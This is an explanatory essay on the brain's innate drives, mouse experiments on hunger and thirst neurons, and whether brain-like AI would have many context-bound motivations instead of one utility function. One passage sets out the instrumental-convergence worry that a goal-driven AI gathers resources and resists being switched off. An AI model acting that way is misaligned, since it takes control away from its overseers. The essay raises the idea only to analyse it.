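# The brain's many innate steering signals and the motivations of brain-like AI

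## Reward, innate drives and learned motivations

Every animal brain has built-in signals that mark some things as good and others as bad, such as hunger, thirst, pain, cold and loneliness. Some neuroscientists and AI safety researchers think evolution guides an animal's learning through many such signals at once, with no single measure of success behind them in the brain. People often conclude that an AI that learned and planned the way the brain does would develop a collection of motivations, each tied to the situations in which it formed, and would lack the one consistent goal that many accounts of dangerous AI assume.

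Both claims use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. In this debate "reward", "want" and "goal" mean different things, though they overlap in everyday speech, and most of the confusion comes from swapping one for another.

### Reinforcement learning in a few steps

A reinforcement learner takes an action in some situation and receives a reward, which is a number. The *reward function* is the rule that turns what happened into that number. For a chess program, it might return 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A *scalar* reward is a single number at each moment, whatever inputs it was computed from.

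Rewards often come late. A chess player learns whether the tenth move was any good only when the game ends, so the learner also keeps a *value estimate*: for each situation, a guess at the total reward still to come. It corrects the guess by comparing it with what happens next. Say the learner passes from situation *s* to situation *s′* and collects reward *r* on the way. The error in its guess is

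δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the value estimate and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that lie further off. The learner then shifts V(s) by some fraction of δ. This is temporal-difference learning. The responses of some dopamine neurons closely track an error of this kind, as the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone recalls in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, and the match gave brain researchers a reason to take the mathematics seriously.

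The learner also needs a *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely, and disappointing ones less so. An "actor-critic" design keeps the policy (the actor) separate from the value estimate (the critic). Some learners also have a *world model*, which predicts what each action would lead to. They can plan by running several courses of action through the model, checking the value estimate at the end of each, and choosing the best. "Model-based reinforcement learning" combines this kind of planning with learning from reward.

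### A child and a juice pouch

A foil pouch of apple juice means nothing to a small child who has never seen one. Then someone puts the straw in her mouth, and sugar reaches her tongue.

In a simple example, that sip has a reward of 1, the child corrects her estimates by half of each error, and there is no discounting. She sees the pouch in the fridge, then has the straw in her mouth, and both situations start with a value of 0. On the first day the sip is unexpected, so the error is 1 and the value of having the straw in her mouth rises to 0.5. On the second day, seeing the pouch leads to a situation worth 0.5, so its own value rises from 0 to 0.25, although seeing the pouch has never itself produced a reward. After a week of daily pouches, that value is about 0.94, and she cries when the fridge door closes.

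The child's response to sugar is an *innate drive*, a built-in source of reward that she had before she ever tried a pouch. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the term in roughly this sense in his series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), where innate drives are the components of the brain's reward function. They can depend on the state of the body, so the same sip of water is more rewarding to a thirsty child than to one who has just drunk two glasses.

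Her wish for the pouch is a *learned motivation*. Nothing in her genes concerns foil pouches, and a child raised elsewhere would have learned to want something else with the same sugar in it. The wish can lead to quite elaborate behavior, such as dragging a chair to the fridge or asking the grandparent who usually says yes. Byrnes's own example is wanting to get out of debt, which is just as far from anything the genome could specify.

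A *utility function* is something else again. It assigns a number U to every possible outcome, and an agent has one if it always takes the action *a* that makes the expected number largest:

Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o

where P(o | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*. An agent whose preferences fit some such function has *coherent preferences*. Wanting juice does not give the child a utility function. For that, all her choices among juice, a nap, the swing and her mother's lap would have to fit one ranking, and the same ranking in the kitchen as in the park. Perhaps they do not. She may prefer juice to the swing when the fridge is in sight and the swing to juice when it isn't, with no change in what either would give her.

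A utility function ranks outcomes, while a reward arrives after the fact and changes the learner. The two are easily confused because both attach numbers to things. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, builds on this distinction. It considers an AI that earns reward for picking up trash. Turner thinks it is more accurate to say that the reward strengthens whatever computations were running when it came, such as those that recognize trash and those that move toward it, than to read it in the usual way, as a measure of how good it is to have the trash put away. What the trained system goes on to pursue is a separate question. De Font Reaulx's slides for a 2026 symposium present the same tension as a puzzle about people. Whatever plays the part of reward in us should be simple enough to correspond to innate signals, but it should also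 be what we are ultimately trying to achieve, and it is hard to find one thing that meets both demands.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

The distinction between innate drives and learned motivations has a rough anatomical counterpart in Byrnes's work. His post *Two subsystems* divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem takes up less than 10 percent and is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The proportions come from the companion post *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, where Byrnes puts the cortex and striatum, both broadly defined, at about 80 percent of human brain volume and the cerebellum at about 10 percent.

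Byrnes says these regions "learn from scratch", meaning that their signals at first help the animal no more often than chance would and become useful only through experience. The genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. The steering subsystem can also change with experience. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive after it wins a run of fights. But this kind of change adjusts something like a single counter, whereas learning in the cortex adjusts an enormous number of connections.

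Sensory signals go to both subsystems. When the child drinks, taste signals reach her cortex, which learns what this drink is like and what comes before it. They also reach the medulla in her brainstem, where innate circuits respond to sugar itself. Byrnes argues that the brain needs both routes. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is usually a bird, using a circuit in the brainstem. Evolution could not have tied this response to a bird detector in the cortex, because the cortex learns its categories during life and genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent birds.

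The same difficulty arises for everything people want that has no fixed sensory sign, such as popularity or a colleague's respect. Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors and places mostly in the striatum. Each one learns to use current activity in the cortex to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as an oncoming laugh or goosebumps. One of them predicts how good or bad the current thought is overall. According to Marblestone's summary, there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors. They link an innate reaction to sugar with the idea of a juice pouch, and an innate social reaction with the idea of an admired scientist.

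Byrnes goes further and claims that *all* human desires, including compassion and the love of justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which describes his 2026 revision, includes two arguments for this claim. One is that MuZero, a program that learns by planning and reward, would act at random forever and never take up a cause if its reward function always returned 0. The other is that a cortex that only predicts what it will sense next can learn what is true but not what ought to be. He admits that this second argument rests on a philosophical principle not everyone accepts.

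This account is one researcher's synthesis, and parts of it are disputed. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, calls it "far from validated in its details". Byrnes thinks evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, because they expect it to contain specialized modules shaped by natural selection. He thinks those who agree with him include the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the inventor Jeff Hawkins, but adds that few people in the field have posed the question at all. His division of the brain into two subsystems also resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution added a mammalian brain and then a human one on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes acknowledges the resemblance but rejects that evolutionary story, holding that the earliest vertebrates already had simple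 forms of both subsystems.

The direct evidence is only suggestive. Developmental studies have found that cortical control of eye, head and limb movements is absent at birth, which is consistent with a cortex that has not yet learned anything useful. But newborns are hard to study. Researchers have argued for decades over whether babies imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and by three months a baby has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Byrnes says that most of his confidence comes from having assumed the hypothesis for years and found that it kept explaining things, which will be less convincing to readers who have not followed that work. On the steering side, neuroscientists have not yet mapped the complete reward circuitry of any mammalian species, according to Marblestone and Payne in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*.

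The inference to AI can hold even if some of these doubts are correct. It depends on the brain having many innate signals and a great capacity to learn, and it could be sound without the stronger claim that the cortex is useless at birth.

### What "brain-like AI" means

*Brain-like AI* is a hypothetical AI that learns and plans by principles similar to the human brain's. No such system with human-level ability exists. Byrnes, who uses the term brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), describes the brain's method as a version of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in artificial form. He guesses that a superintelligent system of this kind will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says it could be sooner or later.

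Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are built differently. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, then adjust it with rewards, for instance for answers that human raters prefer or solutions that pass an automatic check. Byrnes holds that these models' abilities come overwhelmingly from the first stage, a form of imitation that he thinks has no close parallel in biology. In animals, by contrast, innate drives act from birth and learning never stops. These differences limit what an argument from the brain can establish about AI in general. Marblestone concedes that if language models turn out to be the route to general intelligence, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety.

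### The argument in four premises

Safety researchers care about the shape of an AI's motivations because of a familiar worry. An agent that wants to bring about some future state of the world, by whatever route, has reason to gather resources and to resist being switched off, whatever that state happens to be. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it is easiest to see in an agent with a single utility function and nothing to hold it back. The argument from the brain is supposed to show that brain-like AI would be a different kind of agent:

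1. The brain has many innate steering signals.
2. These signals stay distinct enough to shape learning separately.
3. Learning ties the resulting motivations to particular contexts.
4. Reflection does not merge these motivations into one.

Therefore, brain-like AI would have several context-bound motivations instead of one coherent utility function.

Counts of cell types partly support the first premise, which is a claim about biology. Chen and Macosko (2026) report in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the greatest variety of neurons lies outside the regions that contain the most neurons. The second premise is about what happens to the signals after they leave their sources. The child's thirst and her loneliness might each train something different in her, or the brain might add them up into one scalar reward before any learning, in which case the number of sources would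 matter much less. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes compares a brain-like system to an actor-critic learner with a "multi-dimensional value function", which keeps several value estimates where a textbook learner keeps one.

The third premise is that the child's wants stay tied to the kinds of circumstances in which she learned them. She learned to want juice in a kitchen, near a fridge, usually after a nap, so her desire for it stays tied to situations like that. Shard theory, a hypothesis about how reinforcement forms motivations, is the best-known version of this idea. The fourth premise concerns how she might reconcile her wants as an adult. She can notice that she wants sweet drinks at her desk and good teeth at the dentist's, and decide which matters more. If enough of this thinking led her to one settled ranking of everything she cared about, she would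 have a utility function, however scattered her motivations were at first.

The argument also assumes that engineers will give the AI many drives. The definition of brain-like AI does not guarantee this, because the designers write the reward function. Byrnes sorts the possible drives into those a system may need in order to become intelligent at all, such as curiosity; other human drives, including the social drives behind sympathy and guilt; and drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He expects developers to start with the drives that intelligence requires, add whatever serves their commercial purposes, and leave out the social drives, partly because nobody yet knows how the brain produces them.

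## Brain circuits for separate drives

Hunger, thirst and loneliness could all come from a single signal that something is wrong, so their existence alone does not show that the brain has many innate steering signals. To rule out a single signal, an experimenter has to find cells that respond to only one need, switch them on in an animal with no unmet needs, and see the behavior that goes with that need. Switching the cells off in an animal that has the need should stop the behavior.

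Optogenetics allows experiments of this kind in mice. Researchers give only one type of neuron the gene for a light-sensitive protein, then insert an optical fiber into the brain. Flashing light through the fiber makes those neurons fire but not their neighbors. Chemogenetics does the same with an engineered receptor and a drug. The clearest results so far concern hunger and thirst.

### Hunger

Much of the work on hunger concerns AgRP neurons, which sit in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus and are named after agouti-related protein, one of the substances they release. They sense a shortage of energy through hormones in the blood, such as ghrelin and the fat-tissue hormone leptin. As a mouse goes without food, the levels of these hormones shift gradually and the neurons fire more. When researchers killed AgRP neurons in adult mice with a toxin, the mice stopped eating and died, according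 to the review *From Reductionism Toward Integration*. When researchers stimulated the neurons, well-fed mice ate as if they were starving, and their bodies used less energy, as a starving animal's would.

These results suggested that the neurons fire until enough food has restored the hormones to their usual levels. But recordings from awake mice showed that AgRP neurons go quiet within seconds when a mouse sees or smells food, or meets a cue it has learned to associate with food. The drop in firing is often complete before the first bite, and hormones in the blood cannot change that fast. Neurons that are already quiet when a meal starts can hardly be driving it directly.

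One explanation is that the drop in AgRP activity itself teaches the mouse. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), Betley and colleagues found that mice avoided stimulation of their AgRP neurons and came to prefer flavors and places paired with silencing them. On this reading, hunger is unpleasant to the mouse, which is what "negative-valence" means in the title. Food ends the hunger, and the mouse learns to repeat whatever it was doing just before the relief came. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement. Drivers learn to buckle their seat belts in the same way, because buckling stops the chime.

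Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, reached a different conclusion. They stimulated the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food in the cage, at a time of day when mice eat little. Then they switched off the light and put food in. The mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight, and they did so on the very first trial, so they had not needed to learn anything. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Longer stimulation had more effect, up to a ceiling at about half an hour, and the results fitted this curve closely:

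I(x) = I₀ + (I_max − I₀)(1 − e^(−Kx))

Here *x* is the number of minutes of stimulation, I(x) the food eaten afterwards, I₀ the amount a mouse eats with no stimulation, I_max the ceiling, and K a constant that sets how fast intake approaches it. The curve has the shape one would expect if the neurons' activity built up a lasting change elsewhere in the brain, up to a limit. The effect also faded slowly. When mice had to wait 30 minutes for food after stimulation ended, they ate only modestly less. Nobody yet knows which cells store the effect.

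So the neurons can make a mouse eat after they are no longer active, and can also make it work for food. In a test where each pellet required more lever presses than the one before, mice that had just had an hour of stimulation pressed the food lever 223 times on average and a dummy lever 28 times.

The experiments on learning bear more directly on steering. Chen and colleagues offered mice calorie-free strawberry and orange gels and noted which flavor each mouse liked less. On four days they gave the mouse that flavor after 30 minutes of AgRP stimulation, and the other flavor after a sham session. The preferences reversed. In another experiment, mice received a single session of stimulation and then an unfamiliar kind of pellet. They overate those pellets on later days, even without stimulation and with plenty of ordinary food at home. The overeating stopped after they had a night of free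 access to the same pellets in the home cage.

If hunger worked like the seat-belt chime, as an unpleasant signal that one acts to stop, a mouse should press a lever to turn its AgRP neurons off. Mice did not do this in earlier work or in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. They did press a lever to turn the neurons *on*, but only if they had first learned to use the lever with food around. Mice that had learned without food pressed no more than control mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein, so the firing is not pleasant in itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that it makes food more rewarding for some time afterwards, and that the mice learn to value whatever they eat in that period. The groups were small, with three to eight mice each, but the main effects were large and absent in the controls.

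The two accounts conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Betley's avoidance results concern what the mouse does while the neurons are firing, and the gel and pellet results concern what happens after they stop. *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?*, a review of research on appetite, describes AgRP stimulation as aversive when no food is available. A mouse could find hunger unpleasant while it lasts and find its next meal better because of it. In a reward function, Betley's account would be a steady penalty that eating removes, and Chen's would be a higher reward for food once it arrives. The experiments don't show how much each effect contributes.

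One small group of innate cells changes what a mouse later wants, and the effect is specific to food. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* describes mice that lost most of their AgRP neurons soon after birth. They did badly in mazes where they had to learn and remember signs of food. They did normally in a swimming maze and a test of learned fear, neither of which involves food, so their learning was not impaired in general.

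### Thirst

The neurons that drive thirst lie in a different part of the brain, in and around the subfornical organ, a small structure in the forebrain. This organ is one of the few parts of the brain without a barrier that keeps out much of what circulates in the blood. According to *Neural circuits underlying thirst and fluid homeostasis*, a review from Zachary Knight's laboratory, excitatory neurons there respond when the blood becomes too concentrated. They also respond to angiotensin II, a hormone that signals a fall in blood volume or pressure.

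Oka, Ye and Zuker (2015), in *Thirst driving and suppressing signals encoded by distinct neural populations in the brain*, stimulated these excitatory neurons in mice that had already drunk all the water they wanted. The mice began drinking at once, and the effect was highly specific to water. The same organ also contains a population of inhibitory neurons. Stimulating them made dehydrated mice stop drinking immediately, even in the middle of a drink, according to the Kavli Foundation's *Brain's On-Off Thirst Switch Identified*. Joseph Verbalis of Georgetown University, who took no part in the work, told The Scientist that the two populations clearly have opposite effects on thirst.

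Charles Zuker, who leads the laboratory, told Medical Xpress (2015) that the response is "independent of learning, experience, or context". That description fits the urge to drink better than the details of drinking, since an adult laboratory mouse has practiced daily with a water spout.

Chen and colleagues repeated their hunger experiment on thirst neurons in four mice. With the light on, the mice licked the water spout 508 times on average, compared with 3 times without it. But stimulating the neurons for an hour before the water arrived did not change how much they drank. Hunger built up and outlasted the firing of its neurons by tens of minutes, while thirst in this test lasted only as long as the light. This difference is better evidence than the anatomy is against a single "need" signal with sensors in two places, because such a signal would be expected to behave the same way whichever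 sensor triggered it.

The two drives look alike in other respects. Betley's group found that mice avoided stimulation of their thirst neurons as well. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* reports that William Allen, Liqun Luo and colleagues at Stanford also found thirst neurons whose activity is unpleasant. The researchers thought this supported drive reduction, at least for thirst. That theory, some seventy years old, holds that animals act to relieve an unpleasant internal state. Thirst may fit it better than hunger does.

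Thirst neurons also quiet down as drinking begins, long before the body has recovered. A thirsty person feels satisfied after several seconds of gulping, but the blood takes about 10 to 15 minutes to rehydrate, Yuki Oka explains in Neuroscience News' *Mapping the Neural Circuits Governing Thirst*. Vineet Augustine's doctoral thesis at Caltech gives a delay of 15 to 30 minutes before the body starts to absorb the water. The activity of these neurons is closer to a forecast of the body's need than to a measurement of it, as is the activity of hunger neurons that fall silent at the smell of food.

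Some of the cues that silence AgRP neurons are learned, which complicates the argument about AI. The neurons and their effects on appetite are a clear example of an innate drive, but what reduces the drive depends partly on the mouse's experience. Even the simplest drives are therefore not isolated from the rest of the brain. Byrnes's account allows for this, because in it the steering subsystem receives predictions from circuits that learn.

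### When drives compete

Most experiments on motivation offer the animal one goal at a time. *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, a study of hunger in mice, points out that drives in ordinary life probably never work alone and that they compete whenever an animal can satisfy only one of them. For example, a hungry mouse that is afraid of the open field has to choose between staying there to eat and leaving for safety.

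Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger-Driven Motivational State Competition*, used AgRP neurons to test where hunger ranks among rival drives and found that it ranks high. Medical Xpress reported the result as *Hunger may be more motivating than thirst, anxiety, or fear* (2016). The "may" is appropriate, since a ranking for one species in a few laboratory tests could change with the severity of each need. Michael Krashes, one of the researchers, offers an evolutionary reason for having a ranking, which is that animals cannot pursue every motivation at once, and those that consistently picked the right one survived.

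Hunger takes priority over other drives partly by weakening them. *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* reports two standard anxiety tests, which measure how readily a mouse enters exposed places. Mice that had fasted for 24 hours were bolder than those that had fasted for 12 hours or eaten freely. Activating AgRP neurons also made fed mice bolder, and silencing the neurons weakened the effect of fasting. One candidate mechanism is neuropeptide Y, a signaling molecule that AgRP neurons produce in large amounts. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* cites many studies linking neuropeptide Y to both more hunger and less anxiety.

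Other cells in the hypothalamus are even harder to assign to a single need. According to *A lateral hypothalamic neuronal population expressing leptin receptors counteracts anxiety*, one group of neurons that respond to leptin helps regulate eating, drinking and social exploration. AgRP neurons affect appetite, energy use and fear, while thirst involves at least two opposing cell populations in one tiny organ. So there is no reason to expect one type of cell per drive. The balance among drives also changes over a lifetime. Winning fights shifts it in mice, and Chen and Macosko list puberty and body fat among the other factors.

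### Loneliness, nausea and shame

Hunger and thirst both make an animal correct a shortage in its body. The argument about brain-like AI also relies on social drives, because AI safety researchers would most like to copy those. The evidence for social drives is newer and harder to interpret than the evidence for hunger and thirst.

Marblestone's Asterisk essay cites *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, a study from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard. Homeostasis is the regulation of some quantity, such as the water in the blood, within a set range, and the study applies the idea to social contact. Isolation produces an aversive state in mice that the researchers call "loneliness" (their quotation marks). This state drives a mouse to seek out other mice and to interact with them more than usual when it finds them, much as a dehydrated mouse drinks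 more than usual when it finds water. The researchers traced the effect to particular circuits in the hypothalamus.

Chen and Macosko cite an earlier paper by Matthews and colleagues (2016) that links the experience of social isolation to dopamine neurons in a different region, a cluster of cells in the brainstem called the dorsal raphe. The two findings need not conflict, since hunger also involves several connected regions, but it is too early to speak of a single loneliness circuit. The neurons' release of dopamine also matters for how the brain combines its drives, because dopamine is involved in learning from reward.

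All of this rests on the behavior of mice, which also seek each other out for warmth and mating, so a researcher has to exclude these reasons before calling a mouse lonely. The same essay mentions work from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech that gives some help with mating. It concerns a circuit that combines a mouse's internal drive state with social contact to control mating, and the neurons involved differ from Dulac's. Social interest in mice therefore seems to divide into more than one drive.

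Chen and Macosko add to the list, writing that stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea and the experience of isolation. The evidence is not equally strong for all of these. The paper they cite for air hunger is about sensory neurons of the vagus nerve, which lie outside the brain and carry signals into it. According to its title, these neurons control breathing, but an animal whose breathing changes may not feel short of air.

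Only people can report what brain stimulation feels like. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brain to treat or investigate a disorder, and the current occasionally causes an unexpected emotion. Chen and Macosko collect case studies in which patients felt despair, shame, extreme generosity or déjà vu during stimulation of the midbrain and hypothalamus. The report of shame comes from Parvizi and colleagues (2022), who stimulated the human hypothalamus and described complex negative emotions.

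These cases are striking because stimulating an old, deep part of the brain produced feelings as elaborate as shame, but they are very thin evidence. Each case study describes one patient or a few, all ill enough to need electrodes. An electrode also excites every kind of cell near its tip, along with fibers that only pass through, so it cannot target one type of neuron as researchers can with light in mice. Stimulation also produced déjà vu, and nobody supposes that people have an innate drive for that, which suggests that an electrode can cause a vivid experience without being at the source of a drive.

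### Counting types of cells

Experiments of this kind are done on one circuit at a time, but cell atlases offer a way to look at the whole brain at once. Chen and Macosko base their argument on these atlases in a review that they posted as a preprint, without peer review, in February 2026.

For most of the twentieth century, researchers sorted neurons by shape, connections and electrical behavior. In the retina, they found dozens of types this way, each with its own function. The neuroscientist Richard Masland, reasoning from the retina, estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types. Single-cell sequencing later made this sorting more systematic. It measures which genes each cell is using, software groups cells with similar profiles, and researchers treat each group as a type. Spatial methods then map the types to their locations in the brain.

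In 2023 several teams, including Langlieb and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, published atlases of this kind for the entire mouse brain. The atlases distinguish thousands of populations, and all show the greatest variety in the brainstem, the hypothalamus, the thalamus and the pallidum (a set of structures beneath the cortex). The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum hold most of the neurons but consist largely of the same few types, repeated with modest local variations.

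Chen and Macosko plot the number of types in each region of the mouse brain against the number of neurons there, and describe the relation with a power law:

T = cN^α

where T is the number of types, N the number of neurons, and *c* and α are constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope α. If α is below 1, types increase more slowly than neurons, and Chen and Macosko find this in the learning subsystem. If α is above 1, types increase faster than neurons, which is their finding for the steering subsystem. To see how much the exponent matters, take α = 0.2 and α = 1.2 as made-up examples. A region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types in one case and about 16 times as many in the other.

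They explain this by the different work the two subsystems do. A patch of cortex can handle faces or music depending on its input, so evolution can enlarge the cortex by adding more of the same tissue. They point out that the human lineage doubled the size of its cortex relative to that of chimpanzees in only 6 million years, mostly by letting the cells that produce cortical neurons keep dividing. The steering subsystem is more like what programmers call business logic, the special-purpose code that handles tax rules and compliance checks. Each innate response needs its own cells, just as each rule needs its own code. They conclude that the steering subsystem serves as a "high-dimensional" reward function, one with a great many separate inputs.

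The weak point is the inference from many neuron types to many reward signals. Chen and Macosko's main example is swallowing. A circuit in the medulla activates dozens of head muscles in the right order, while adjusting to breathing, so that food does not enter the airway, and to what the mouth and stomach already contain. A mouse could do this without its cortex learning to want something new. They describe swallowing as one of hundreds of such innate patterns. Each may need specialized neurons, but none has to reward or punish anything.

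The retina, which processes images, also has dozens of precisely arranged cell types. Such variety seems to go with any circuit whose job evolution has worked out in detail, whether that job is detecting movement, coordinating a swallow or making water attractive to a thirsty animal. The cell-type counts therefore support the claim that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a great deal of innate, special-purpose machinery, but they don't show how much of it produces reward. The counts also depend on how the software divides cells into groups, although this is unlikely to explain so large a difference between the hypothalamus and the cortex.

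Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for "the inspiration for the subsystem concept" and for help with the writing. They also thank Marblestone, who has cited an atlas paper by Fei Chen and colleagues as support for Byrnes. The agreement among the three accounts is therefore much weaker evidence than if each had arrived at the two subsystems independently. However, several teams built the atlases and found the same pattern, and that pattern doesn't depend on Byrnes's theory. Chen and Macosko also suggest that AI systems are hard to align because they lack a reward function this rich. Whether that is right depends on how having many drives affects behavior, as well as on how many drives there are.

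Identifying the brain's reward signals would take much longer than cataloguing its cell types. Most cell types in the steering regions are very rare, and a whole population may number only a few thousand neurons. For each type, researchers would have to repeat what they have done with AgRP neurons, which is to find out what makes the cells fire, switch them on and off, and check days later whether the animal has come to want different things. They have done all of this for hunger and most of it for thirst, and they have made a good start on loneliness. Byrnes's guess that the steering subsystem sends out hundreds or thousands of distinct signals may prove right, but the number of cell types cannot settle the question.

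## One reward with many terms, or many teaching signals

Different groups of cells produce hunger, thirst and loneliness, but the second premise in the argument about brain-like AI also requires these signals to stay distinct when they shape learning. Researchers who agree that the brain has "many signals" can mean three different things by the phrase.

### Three meanings of "many signals"

They may mean a *summed reward*. Many innate drives feed the reward function, but it puts out a single number:

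r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r on the right is the reward one drive contributes, such as the reward for water on the tongue, and each weight w is how much that drive counts at the moment. Byrnes holds a view of this kind. In his view, when a prisoner refuses to give up a secret under torture, the pain is negative reward, other people's admiration is positive reward, and whether the prisoner talks depends on the balance between them.

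They may instead mean *separate rewards*. Food would train one set of value estimates and water another, so the animal would have both V_food(s) and V_water(s) for each situation s and combine them only when it had to choose.

*Local teaching signals* are a broader idea, because many of them are not rewards. Different parts of the brain would learn from different signals, possibly at different ages. Marblestone proposed this in a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, and he still favors it. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that machine-learning researchers tend to like mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next word. Evolution may have produced many complicated ones, for different brain areas and stages of development.

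His Asterisk essay gives the example of a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how an infant might learn where other people are looking. The model starts with an innate detector for one thing setting another in motion, which labels the likely cause of the motion as a hand. Because people tend to look at their hands, the learned idea of a hand, together with an innate face detector, can then teach the infant to read gaze. The signal works as a label, and nothing in this sequence is good or bad for the infant.

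The evidence from real brains is patchier. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the part of the fly brain that learns associations. This is hard to reconcile with a single broadcast reward, but it fits separate rewards as well as it fits local teaching signals. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a young bird's note matches the song it remembers from its tutor. The same circuits suppress this signal when the bird sings to a mate. A teaching signal can therefore be specific to one skill and depend on the social setting, but the bird's brain could also add that signal to an overall reward.

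### Thought Assessors

Byrnes combines a summed reward with a large set of other teaching signals. The learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors are easiest to follow with flinching. When something small and dark skitters toward a person's body, innate circuits make the person flinch. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives activity from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. In simplified form, predictor *k* learns from the error

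ε_k = y_k − ŷ_k

where ŷ_k is its prediction and y_k is what the steering subsystem then did. Inputs that helped the prediction keep their connections, and unhelpful ones weaken. Cortical neurons that stand for spiders turn out to be helpful. Since the word "spider" activates them too, a remark that there is a spider on your back can set off the flinch predictor, even if nobody has ever said it to you before.

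Unlike the reward error δ, this error concerns only whether flinching happened, not whether it was good. A brain could have hundreds of these errors and still have just one reward.

Byrnes thinks the brain makes many predictions, but only its prediction of overall "valence", meaning how motivating a thought is, drives choice. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he identifies the valence predictor with the critic in an actor-critic learner and guesses that it fills around 20 percent of the extended striatum in rodents. The hundreds of other predictions, which he calls visceral predictions, share a much smaller area, and each takes up a tiny fraction of a percent. His earlier phrase "multi-dimensional value function" is therefore easy to misread as meaning that many predictions drive choice. He accepts that someone could call a predictor of food its own value system, but thinks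 the label is misleading.

All the predictions go to the steering subsystem, which can respond to them differently depending on the state of the body. This link is very important when an animal's needs change suddenly.

### Food on the left, water on the right

Suppose a rat has learned a maze with two arms. The left arm leads to food, worth 4, and the right arm to water, worth 3. The rat learned these values when hunger and thirst each had a weight of 1. Then it goes a day without water but eats well, so the weight on thirst rises to 2 and the weight on hunger falls to 0.5.

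| What the rat stored | Left arm | Right arm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate values, with the new weights | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Right |
| A single total, learned with the old weights | 4 | 3 | Left |

With separate values the rat goes to the water at once, but with a stored total it goes to the food, because the total doesn't include which drive produced it. The rat does eventually adjust. If it corrects its estimate by half of each error, one trip to the left arm, which now yields only 2, lowers that arm's value from 4 to 3, and a second trip lowers it to 2.5. By then it has made at least one wasted trip while thirsty.

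A rat with a single reward could also turn right immediately, in one of two ways. It could treat thirst as part of the situation and keep one value for the left arm when thirsty and another when hungry, which works if it has been thirsty in the maze before. Or it could plan, by remembering that the right arm holds water and evaluating that outcome with its current reward function. The function still returns a single number, but the number for the right arm is now 6.

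Rats sometimes behave as if they had stored the total. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) describes a 1952 experiment by Thistlethwaite in which thirsty rats learned the way to water in a maze. When they were suddenly hungry instead, they kept going to the water and ignored a place that had food until they had tasted the food while hungry.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found much the same with a lever and a chain. Hungry rats learned that the lever gave sugar water and the chain gave food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and disconnected the lever and chain. The rats tried the lever no more often than the chain. Rats that had earlier received pellets and sugar water while thirsty, with no lever or chain present, tried the lever much more than the chain. So rats apparently had to learn from experience that sugar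 water is especially good when they are thirsty.

### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested a harder case, in which rats learned to dislike a cue and then developed a need they had never felt. Each of the twelve rats had a tube that delivered liquid straight into its mouth. When a metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, a squirt of brine as salty as the Dead Sea followed. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, some pressing themselves against the far wall.

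One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been short of it. The next day the levers appeared again, at first with no liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats went up to it, then grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down over 1,000 percent more than on any previous day, although pushing it had never produced anything. Their behavior toward the sugar lever and the neutral lever did not change.

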